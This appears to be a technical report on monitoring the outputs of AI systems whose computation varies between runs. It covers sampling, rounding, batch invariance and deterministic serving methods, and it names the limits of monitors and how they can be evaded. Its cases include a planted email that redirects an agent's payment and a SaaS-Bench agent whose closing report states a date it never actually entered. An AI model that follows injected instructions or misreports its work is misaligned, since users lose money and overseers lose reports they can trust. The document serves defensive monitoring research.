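# Monitoring the outputs of AI systems whose computation varies between runs

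## What a monitor at the output can see and decide

Output monitoring means checking an AI system by inspecting what it produces, not the computation behind it. The output may be text from a chatbot, numbers from a forecasting model, or commands from an agent, which is a language model connected to software tools such as a payment service. A monitor is a separate program that inspects these outputs at the system's output interface while the system is in use and gives a verdict of accept, reject or undecided. Customers of commercial AI services have much the same view of a system as a monitor does. Solberg (2026) observes in *Sable* that a client who sends a prompt to a hosted language model gets only text back.

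The main difficulty is nondeterminism. The same input can lead to different outputs on different runs because the system draws random numbers and rounds its arithmetic, and because busy servers group requests differently from moment to moment. Much of this variation is benign, meaning that every run followed the approved computation correctly. A useful monitor allows benign variation but still catches wrong outputs.

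Computer scientists call the study of such monitors runtime verification. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a monitor that reads an execution step by step and reports after each step whether a property holds, has failed, or remains undecided. The first two verdicts are permanent, because the monitor gives them only when no continuation could overturn them. For example, if a company must never pay the same invoice twice, the monitor rejects the execution when the company pays an invoice a second time. Until then, the verdict stays undecided for as long as the system runs, because a repeat payment could still follow. A monitor that checks only whether the current payment repeats an earlier one can answer immediately.

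### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A sampling procedure then uses these scores to choose one token, which is added to the text.

How much chance enters the choice depends on a setting called the temperature, T. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of choosing it is

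pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "paid" with a logit of 5.0 and "sent" with a logit of 4.0. At a temperature (T) of 1, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5, they are 88% and 12%. At T = 0, the procedure always picks the token with the highest logit, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

Most software that serves language models samples tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick, which *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes. The software may first discard the tokens with the lowest scores. It then draws a random number gᵢ for each token from a fixed distribution, computes ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ, and picks the token with the largest total. If the draws are 0.2 for "paid" and 1.5 for "sent", the totals at T = 1 are 5.2 and 5.5, so it picks "sent". At T = 0.5 the same draws give 5.1 and 4.75, so it picks "paid". The seed is the number that fixes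 these draws, so the same seed, settings and logits always produce the same token.

The logits can differ in their last digits between runs. At a near-tie, such as when the top two logits are 5.2000 and 5.1999, a rounding difference of 0.0002 can change which token is chosen. That token becomes part of the input to every later step, so a difference in the fourth decimal place can lead to a different paragraph.

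### Why running the system again is a poor check

The simplest check would be to run the system a second time on the same input and compare the outputs. This is an established method in software testing, where a tester often has no correct answer to compare an output with. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, calls this the oracle problem and describes two of the usual ways around it. A tester can run the function twice and expect the same result, or run two programs that should agree and treat any disagreement as a possible bug. Traditional safety engineering also assumes that systems behave deterministically. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists deterministic behaviour, as the basis for testability, among the foundations of that discipline that AI systems remove.

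Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on the model Qwen3-235B under greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so a fixed seed would not have helped. The runs would have matched most often if one output had appeared 921 times and the other 79 once each. Even then, two runs picked at random would differ about 15% of the time, so a monitor that demanded an exact match between runs would reject at least about 15% of correct responses to this prompt.

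Agreement between runs is weak evidence too. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of a set of simulated banking tasks. One task was to divide $40,000 among business partners. Gemini 4 Argon got it wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven. In all fifteen failures, the models issued the same payments, which gave one partner $165 too much. Any two of Gemini's attempts would therefore have agreed on the wrong payments.

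### From one right answer to a set of acceptable ones

A relation describes a nondeterministic system better than a function does, because one input can have several acceptable outputs. Let R(x) be the set of acceptable outputs for input x. The specification is the rule that determines R(x), and the monitor has to decide whether the output y is in R(x). Comparing y with the output of a second run treats the system as a function, since it assumes that x has only one right output and that any other output is an error.

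*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) gives an example from ordinary programming. The specification requires the new value of a variable x to be at least 3x², where x is the old value. One program multiplies x by 13 and another multiplies it by 19. If x starts at 2, the new value must be at least 12, and both programs are correct because they produce 26 and 38. If x starts at 5, the new value must be at least 75. The programs produce 65 and 95, so only the second is correct. They also change another variable in different ways, but this doesn't affect their correctness because the specification does not constrain that variable.

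The wording of a message can often vary between runs without affecting whether the output is correct. For example, an assistant that pays a company's invoices might receive a €4,200 bill from a paper supplier whose account on file ends in 31. In run A, the assistant transfers €4,200 to that account and writes "I have paid the invoice." In run B, it makes the same transfer and writes "Done, €4,200 is on its way to the supplier." In run C, it writes the same message as in run A but sends the money to an account ending in 86, which it found in an email. A monitor that compares each message with run A wrongly rejects run B and wrongly accepts run C. A specification that fixes the sum and the account but leaves the wording free correctly accepts runs A and B and rejects run C.

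Developers of agent tests already grade this way. In *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, sampling changes the conversation from trial to trial, but the required changes to the database stay the same. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checks the final state of the business records, so different sequences of steps can pass, while a wrong, missing or extra effect fails. Setting the boundary of R(x) takes care because even the number of payments can vary between valid outcomes. In a trial run of one Bank-World task, a single credit of $204 and two credits of $121 and $83 were equally valid.

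The input x also has to include more than the request. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes two recorded banking runs that closely resemble runs A and C. Both make the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. The legitimate transfer goes to an account that the lookup returned, while the other goes to an account that appears only in a planted email. A monitor cannot tell the two runs apart from the final call alone. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an accounts-payable assistant to approve a payment of 86,400 if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file puts the limit at 100,000, but a later notice has cut it to 50,000. A monitor without the notice would test the output against the wrong set.

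Membership in R(x) is a property of a single output, but for the system to be correct, every output it might produce for x must be in R(x). *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the corresponding requirement for software, that the specification allow every behaviour of the implementation. A monitor sees only one behaviour per run, and the chance that one run succeeds can be much higher than the chance that many runs all succeed. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but the estimated chance of succeeding in all of 20 attempts at a task averaged 47.5%.

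### Acceptable output and approved computation

Whether an output is acceptable is a separate question from whether the approved computation produced it, with the agreed model, number format and sampling settings. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what a provider might run instead to save money, including a smaller model, a more coarsely rounded copy of the advertised model, a shortened context, or a stored answer to a similar request. When such substitutions are rare, a monitor cannot detect them from the visible text alone. Faults can also change the computation without anyone intending it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being sampled, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts.

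The expected model can produce an unacceptable output, and a substituted model can produce an acceptable one. In a Bank-World task on equipment financing, Claude Opus 5.5 was authorised to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. In five of eight attempts it paid them $19,200 and $13,600. Nobody had swapped the model, so a perfect check of origin would have passed all five attempts.

An output can be acceptable even when it comes from the wrong model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave twelve model configurations a budget for buying financial data. On one valuation task, all twelve made the same four purchases, spent $0.030 each and passed. If a provider had replaced one of these models with another without disclosing it, the purchases would have been just as harmless and would have shown no sign of the swap. The model's identity still matters, because one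 acceptable output is weak evidence of how that model will behave on later requests. When sellers asked for a second payment for data already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

Evidence of origin is usually indirect. One method is replay, in which a trusted copy of the model and its software, called the reference, processes the same input and the delivered output to check whether the output agrees with its own computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which concerns cryptographic proofs of such a recomputation, states that the proof is not evidence that the original execution took place. A monitor at the output cannot distinguish a stored answer from an identical one written by the approved model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims only to detect a substitute whose behaviour differs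 substantially from that of the intended model.

### False alarms, misses and where to draw the line

A monitor raises a false alarm if it rejects run B and misses if it accepts run C. Suppose the assistant issues 1,000 payments in a month, 990 of them acceptable and 10 not, and the monitor rejects 30 of the 990 and 8 of the 10. Its false alarm rate, the share of acceptable payments it rejects, is 30/990, or about 3%. Its miss rate, the share of unacceptable payments it accepts, is 2/10, or 20%. Of the 38 rejected payments, 8 are unacceptable. The same monitor would raise at least one false alarm in almost every month, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is measured per token, response, payment or monitoring period.

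Two settings control these errors. The tolerance is the largest difference between two results that still counts as agreement. If the supplier bills in dollars and the assistant pays in euros, the monitor might convert the amount itself and treat a gap of up to two cents as agreement. The alarm threshold is the score, or the amount of accumulated evidence, at which the monitor raises an alarm. A crude threshold would be three disagreements in a week. Karvonen and colleagues score each delivered token by how far it falls short of the token the reference would have chosen, average the scores over a batch, and flag the batch when the average exceeds a threshold. They choose that threshold using a calibration set, a collection of outputs from trusted runs that shows how large benign variation gets.

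Loosening either setting reduces false alarms and generally increases misses, and changing the specification can have the same effect. Kekatos and colleagues tested two payment rules on recorded banking runs of the model GPT-4o. The first rule prohibited transfers without a recorded approval. None of the recordings contained an approval, and the rule fired on 44.0% of benign runs and missed 20.8% of successful attacks. The second, narrower rule prohibited transfers to a payee absent from earlier account data. It fired on 24.0% of benign runs and missed 30.0% of successful attacks. The reduction in false alarms is uncertain because there were only 25 benign runs, and the 95% interval around the 24.0% extends from 11.5% to 43.4%. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which includes a test on screening supplier invoices, treats a miss as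 the more harmful error in accounts payable and scores it separately.

### What stays out of sight

A monitor at the output cannot see internal states. Bollig describes a system in which an internal error can occur and the visible signals afterwards are exactly those of an error-free run, so no observer of those signals can ever detect the error. The invoice assistant could have a similar fault. It might copy account numbers from emails when it should look them up. Its transfers would then be correct, and the monitor would have nothing to reject, until an email gave a false number.

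Effects can also bypass the monitor. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) leaves the language model's internal state out of its analysis and describes only the commands through which the model can affect the world. This works only if the surrounding software can intercept every such command before it reaches another program. If the assistant can also log in to the bank through an unmonitored web browser, an accept verdict on the payment commands does not cover transfers made there.

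A monitor that reads only an agent's messages is in an even worse position, because the messages may not match the records. Li and colleagues warn that agents can send an acceptable reply and leave the records unchanged. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), an agent entered a supplier's bill with the wrong date, noticed the error, tried to correct it and did not check whether the correction had worked. Its closing report, 86 steps later, gave the date it had meant to enter.

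## Why the same input gives different outputs

The sources of variation between runs act at different times. Random sampling can change the output on every run. Rounding can change it from one moment to the next on a shared server, because the load varies. A different type of GPU (the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic) or a new software version matters only when someone moves or updates the system. Replaying the input on a reference system with the same hardware and software avoids differences between installations, but it cannot easily recreate the server's load at the moment of the original answer.

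### Random sampling

At any temperature above zero, otherwise identical runs can differ unless they use the same seed. How much they differ depends on the question. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent medical prompts to two small models on a local GPU, 20 times each. Two open-ended prompts, one about choosing a treatment and one about the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, produced between 14 and 20 different replies out of 20. For a third prompt, which required only a laboratory value from a note, one model gave the same reply all 20 times and the other gave three different replies.

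At temperature 0, every prompt got 20 identical replies, with or without a fixed seed, but the server was handling only one request at a time. On a shared server, replies can differ even at temperature 0 because of how computers add numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so they round the results of most additions, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238 rounds to 1,240. If it starts with 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, the result rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again.

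Floating-point addition, which computers use for fractions, is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He shuffled eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up each time. The exact sum was zero, but the computer returned 102 different totals, the largest about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Errors that small rarely matter, but language models usually run in much coarser number formats. A common one, bfloat16, stores each number in 16 bits and uses only 7 of them for the digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. In bfloat16 the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, and anything in between rounds to one or the other. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two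 small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when it adds 0.0027. In FP32 both orders give the same total.

Rounding is deterministic, so a program that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same total every time. The totals from two runs can differ only if something changes the order.

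### Batch size and server load

A widespread explanation, which Thinking Machines disputes, is that the order of addition changes because GPUs work in parallel. Thousands of threads each compute part of a sum, and if each thread adds its part to a running total when it finishes, the parts are added in the order the threads finish. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation in a sentence that Thinking Machines quotes.

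Floating-point numbers and parallel threads are not enough on their own to make a GPU's results vary. Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, using both, and got results that were identical to the last bit. Kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, mostly avoid adding numbers in whatever order the threads finish. If there are many sums to compute, each processor core can do a whole sum alone. If a kernel has to split a sum of 100 numbers, it can compute five partial sums of 20 and then combine them in a fixed order. He reports that a language model typically produces a token without any step where the order of addition depends on which thread finishes first.

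The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum among several cores, which groups the numbers differently. Horace He computed the first row of a matrix product once on its own and once as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed by exactly the same amount each time he ran the script.

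How a server divides a single request can have a similar effect. Servers often store their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it later. If a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32, a prompt of 128 tokens takes four blocks. But if the server has already stored its work on the first 80 tokens, a kernel that handles stored and new tokens separately needs three blocks for those 80 and two for the remaining 48. The kernel then groups its additions differently, although the prompt is the same.

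A server can be deterministic even though each of its users sees variation. Given the same set of requests, it returns the same results, but a user controls only one of those requests. If the invoice assistant sends a request at night, when the server processes it alone, and again at noon, when the server batches it with thirty requests from other customers, the server performs two slightly different calculations, each of which is repeatable. The server lacks batch invariance, which would make a request's result independent of the other requests in its batch. He notes that servers running on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

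Thinking Machines tested this effect by running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which gave 80 different outputs of 1,000 tokens each. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The most common version appeared only 78 times, so an exact-match check would have rejected at least about 93% of the answers. Knowing only the number of versions would put that minimum at 15%. When the company replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers were identical.

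Bellibatlu and colleagues found the same contrast on a much smaller scale. They repeated their temperature-zero tests while sending one to three other requests to the server at the same time. Of twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting, all of which had been repeatable before, four now gave different replies across 20 attempts. Fixing the seed didn't prevent this. The prompt that asked only for a laboratory value still got the same reply every time.

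Thread timing may still matter in some installations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic way of splitting a matrix multiplication in which the partial sums are added in order of arrival. An operator can test for this by repeating a request at temperature 0 on an otherwise idle server. If the replies still differ, load is not the cause.

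### Hardware, software and the number of GPUs

The type of GPU affects rounding in two ways. Software libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs, which add numbers in different orders. The circuits that multiply matrices also round intermediate results differently from one generation of GPU to the next, in ways the manufacturer has not officially documented. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of test problems at temperature 0, using three types of Nvidia GPU with identical software. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different texts on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single type of GPU, where only the composition of the batches varied, between 0% and 25% of pairs of runs differed.

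The number of GPUs can affect the output because a large model may be spread over several of them, which changes how the computer splits up its sums. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two.

Changing the software can change a model's output even on the same hardware. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that replacing only the software that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Verma also cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on a mathematics test differed by up to 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs. Rounding explains only part of that gap, because some programs also had different default settings.

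Differences between installations normally stay constant until someone changes an installation, but there are exceptions. Some software times several candidate kernels during setup and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the same GPU, it chose a different kernel for one of nine matrix shapes. Differences between installations also become differences between runs when a provider distributes requests over several types of GPU.

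### Expert routing

Many large models have an additional step that can magnify small rounding differences. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can replace one with the other, which can change the layer's output much more than the same difference would in a model without experts. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training language models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another, although both programs hold the same model.

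Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often a mixture-of-experts model sends the same text to different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then processed the same texts in a second program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average discrepancy between the two programs' token probabilities, measured as KL divergence, was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a smaller model without experts. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about the effect of routing. When Ma and colleagues forced the second program to reuse the expert choices of the first, the discrepancy in the larger model fell to 0.00075, so routing caused about half of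 it.

Routing magnifies rounding differences, whether they come from the server load or from a new installation. If the arithmetic is identical, the model chooses the same experts. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, is also a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers stopped varying once the kernels were batch-invariant.

### How a rounding difference becomes a different text

A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token is chosen. In bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit can be 18.25 or 18.375 but nothing in between. Suppose that, before the last rounding step, "paid" has a logit of 18.33 and "sent" has 18.29. They round to 18.375 and 18.25, and "paid" is chosen. In another run, the additions happen in a different order and "paid" comes out at 18.31. Now both logits round to 18.25, and the software breaks the tie, for example by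 taking the token with the lower number in its vocabulary. If "sent" also changes, to 18.32, it rounds up to 18.375 and is chosen.

Yuan and colleagues recorded an example that fits this pattern closely. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125 and the second to a tie. A single rounding step in this range would produce that difference.

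Near-ties are rare, but a long text has many steps at which one can occur. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million steps and found that the gap between the two leading tokens is typically between 4 and 19, depending on the model. At about 1% of steps, it is below 0.1. Moving from one type of GPU to another shifted the gap by a median of 0.063, which is enough to change which token ranks first at some of these steps. At the first token where the outputs of two GPUs differed, the median gap was 0.125.

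*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often batching changes the token a model produces at a given step. It compared outputs from batches of various sizes with those from a batch-invariant version of the same model, counting only steps where the preceding text was still identical. Across five models and three tests, the token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps. If the chance were 0.5% at every step and the steps were independent, batching would change about 63% of 200-token replies and almost all 2,000-token replies.

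Once a token differs, the two runs continue from different texts. Yuan and colleagues describe this divergence as a gradual accumulation of small errors, but measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest a more sudden change. They tracked the model's stored representation of the text and found that the difference between the two versions stayed small and level until the first changed token, where it jumped by a factor of at least 12 in the final layer. A monitor can therefore meaningfully compare the two computations up to the first different token. After that, even large differences in the logits may reflect only the difference in the texts.

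### Why reasoning models diverge most

Yuan and colleagues made the most systematic measurements of the effect on answers in a study presented at NeurIPS in 2025. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They ran each model at temperature 0 in twelve configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

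The table gives bfloat16 results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The first column of numbers is the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations. The second is the standard deviation of each problem's answer length, averaged over all problems.

| Model | Type | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 9.15 | 9,190 |
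| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 4.60 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | other | 1.71 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | other | 1.92 | 119 |

With only 30 problems, one answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points, so the 9.15 points amount to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has more problems, the standard deviations for the four models were only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The texts varied far more than the scores did. For the first model in the table, more than 90% of the MATH500 problems produced different texts across the configurations, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Since FP32 changes little except the size of the rounding errors, this is strong evidence that rounding is the cause, whatever makes the order of addition vary.

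Reasoning models diverge most for two reasons. Their answers are longer, so there are more steps at which the two most probable tokens can be almost equally likely, and Yuan and colleagues found that this happens often in these models. However, the contrast in answer length is partly due to the experiment's design. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the other two models only 2,048, so the other two models' answer lengths had much less room to vary.

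Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variation when models sample at random, but the evidence for this is weaker. On AIME'24, with 64 sampled answers per problem, the first model's average accuracy varied more across configurations in FP32 than in bfloat16. They attribute this to the small number of problems, which makes it hard to separate the effect of rounding from chance.

### When the output is an action

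For an agent, an early difference in wording can lead to a different action. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents that tried to fix reported software faults. Even at temperature 0, runs on the same task soon diverged. The median position of the first different token was 56 for one model and 32 for another.

In one task, the agent had to add a function to a component called Paginator in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run began to describe a plan to search for the Paginator class, and the other a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. An agent's tools can also behave differently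 from run to run, but these two runs diverged before either used a tool.

Overall success rates also varied, with one of the agents solving between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in ten repetitions at temperature 0. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that search for information. Across 100 tasks with ten runs each, the agent's first search query largely determined the rest of its path. How soon the runs diverged depended strongly on the model. By the second step, runs with a Llama model had diverged on about half of the tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for runs with Claude and GPT-5.

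Bellibatlu and colleagues tested how actions vary between runs by giving two small models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital records system, five times each. At a temperature of 0.7, one of the models issued medical orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 they differed between runs. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 28 tasks the orders contained different codes, values or doses. For example, it recorded the same blood pressure reading as "118/77" in one run, as 118 in a second and as 77 in a third. The models were small and heavily compressed, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger systems. Nothing had gone wrong with the computation, so all of this variation was benign, even though many of the orders were wrong.

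### Four causes that can look alike

Benign variation is only one possible reason that an output differs from the one a monitor expects. Another is misconfiguration, where an operator has changed the input or the settings without noticing. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, runs before and after midnight received different inputs because the standard prompt template of one Llama model contains the current date. As a result, up to 37.6% of problems falsely appeared to depend on the type of GPU. A wrong setting can also make a model look like a weaker one. Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on a mathematics test when Verma limited its answers to 256 tokens, and 93.2% when the limit was 1,024 tokens.

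The remaining two causes are a hardware fault, in which a damaged chip miscalculates without reporting an error, and tampering, such as a provider substituting a more coarsely rounded copy of the model. Both can change the logits, and small changes show up first at near-ties, as they do with benign rounding. Suppose a monitor expects "Queens, New York" and receives "New York City". Other users' requests, a new date in the prompt, a faulty chip or a substituted model could each have produced that same text.

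The size of the logit gap is a useful clue because benign rounding mostly swaps tokens that are nearly tied, but it is not conclusive. In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, whenever batching changed a token, the alternative was among the three highest-scoring candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the changes involved a token outside the top 50, although nobody had tampered with anything.

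## Making the computation repeatable, and what that costs

If an operator eliminates benign rounding differences, the approved system has exactly one possible output for each input and seed, and a swapped token can only come from a wrong setting, a fault or tampering. A monitor can run the reference with the same input and seed and reject any output that is not identical. It needs no tolerance that could let small deviations through, so a single mismatch is enough to reject an output. In the Feynman test, this rule would have rejected more than 90% of the answers from the ordinary server and none from the server with batch-invariant kernels.

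The monitor can still miss a substitution if it compares only text, because another model may write the same short answer. The test is much stricter if the operator also delivers the logits or a hash of them (a short fingerprint computed from the data), since a different model is very unlikely to produce exactly the same logits.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines what a server must guarantee for this to work. With the model, number formats, hardware and software fixed, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state (including the seed) must produce identical logits and tokens at every position both runs reach. If one run stops after 200 tokens and the other after 300, the first 200 must agree. The definition does not cover speed or how the server groups its requests.

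A fixed seed makes a request's random draws repeatable only if they don't depend on the other requests in its batch. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that a standard sampling function fails this condition. The serving program SGLang replaces that function with one that computes the random numbers for the Gumbel-Max trick directly from the seed. The operator still has to deal with variation caused by rounding.

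### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order, no matter how many requests the server processes together. Many of a model's operations handle each number separately, so they have no order to keep constant. Thinking Machines had to change the three that involve sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. If a single core always processes the whole list, the squares are always added in the same order. When the batch is small, the simplest batch-invariant kernel leaves some cores idle rather than splitting the lists. This wastes some capacity, but small batches finish quickly.

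Software libraries choose a matrix multiplication kernel based on the size of the matrices. They can also use a different hardware instruction for a small batch, which may add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines compiles one version of the kernel and uses it for every batch size.

Attention is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text. A model generates one token at a time, so when the batch is small, the kernel has to split these sums to keep the GPU's cores busy. Leaving cores idle would be very slow for a long text. Ordinary kernels divide the earlier tokens into as many equal parts as they need to fill the GPU, so they might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 at one moment and five parts of 200 at another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts and lets their number vary. With parts of 256, it always splits 1,000 tokens into three full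 parts and one of 232. The server also stores new tokens alongside the earlier ones before the kernel starts adding, so the boundaries don't depend on how much of the text the server had already processed.

These restrictions slow the server down. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from a server with one GPU. The ordinary version took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. An improved attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary version took. These figures are for a prototype that the company had not put much effort into optimising.

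Estimates of the slowdown for single operations differ widely. Thinking Machines found that its matrix multiplication kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the company's kernel on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B and found that its peak speed was 63% lower than the library's.

Gond and colleagues also measured whole workloads in SGLang, whose deterministic mode uses batch-invariant kernels. When all requests were available at the start, this mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. Waiting times changed more. The median time per answer rose from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests per second, and from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds at 18. A slower server reaches its capacity sooner, after which requests queue.

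Every request in a batch runs through the same kernels, so one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down all the others. In another test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven required a deterministic answer, total throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

### Computing with more digits

A second approach makes the rounding errors smaller without changing the order of addition. LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025, stores a model's weights in bfloat16 to save memory but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. Nearly tied tokens then swap ranks much less often, because a rounding difference can only reverse a gap in scores smaller than itself.

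Cooper and colleagues show why no level of precision can eliminate swaps while the order of addition varies. The share of steps with a gap below a small value is roughly proportional to that value, so errors ten times smaller cause about a tenth as many swaps.

Tests of LayerCast covered three types of GPU, three models and four sets of problems. In five of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, some texts still differed between GPU types, though never for more than 0.51% of problems. On a single type of GPU, no text differed between runs. Comparing texts would therefore raise few false alarms. A monitor that compares logits could not require exact equality, because the gap between the top two logits was identical to the last bit at only 2% to 4% of steps when the A100 was compared with the other two GPU types.

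When Chu and colleagues timed five models in batches of eight, LayerCast took between 2.3 and 4.7 times as long as ordinary bfloat16. One reason is that the GPU creates and reads a temporary FP32 copy of the weights that is twice the size of the original.

### Repairing differences inside the server

Since few tokens change, a server can also use its fast kernels and correct the differences before the user sees them. LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues introduced in January 2026, works this way. Its checks run inside the operator's server, so they are part of the system and do not replace a monitor at the output.

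Suppose the server works in windows of four tokens and has already settled the first. It generates the other three with its ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is convenient, then processes all four again in a single pass. This pass always has the same shape, so the kernels add numbers in the same order every time. The pass produces the model's choice of next token after each of the four.

If the checking pass's first three choices match the three generated tokens, the server releases them together with the fourth choice. If the second choice differs, the server keeps the first generated token, takes the second from the checking pass, discards the third and continues from there. Every pass yields at least one new token, so the server cannot get stuck. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, because the old ones contain rounding differences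 that could affect later tokens.

Checking many tokens in one pass uses the GPU efficiently, but after a mismatch near the start of a long window, the server must recompute every token that follows. When Gond and colleagues used windows of 32 tokens, the server recomputed 6.8% of tokens, compared with 46.4% for windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests in one pass, for example eight windows of 32 tokens.

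In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, more than twice as many as SGLang's deterministic mode. Even when every request had to be deterministic, it was faster than SGLang's mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the eighth. Chu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, ran tests on a different GPU and found that answers took 48% to 72% longer than with ordinary decoding in batches of eight, and more than twice as long in batches of 64.

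LLM-42 has two drawbacks for monitoring. It cannot reuse stored work on earlier parts of a conversation, which is a problem for agents that resend a long history at every step. It also lets users request determinism for individual answers, which saves money but reveals to the operator which answers someone may check. A dishonest operator could follow the approved computation for those requests and use a cheaper model for the rest.

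### Verifying only the close calls

MarginGate, which Chu and colleagues published in May 2026, reduces the amount of checking. After each step, the server computes the gap between the two highest logits and accepts the token if the gap is at least a chosen value. Otherwise, it repeats the step with deterministic kernels and, if the results differ, uses the deterministic token and its intermediate results.

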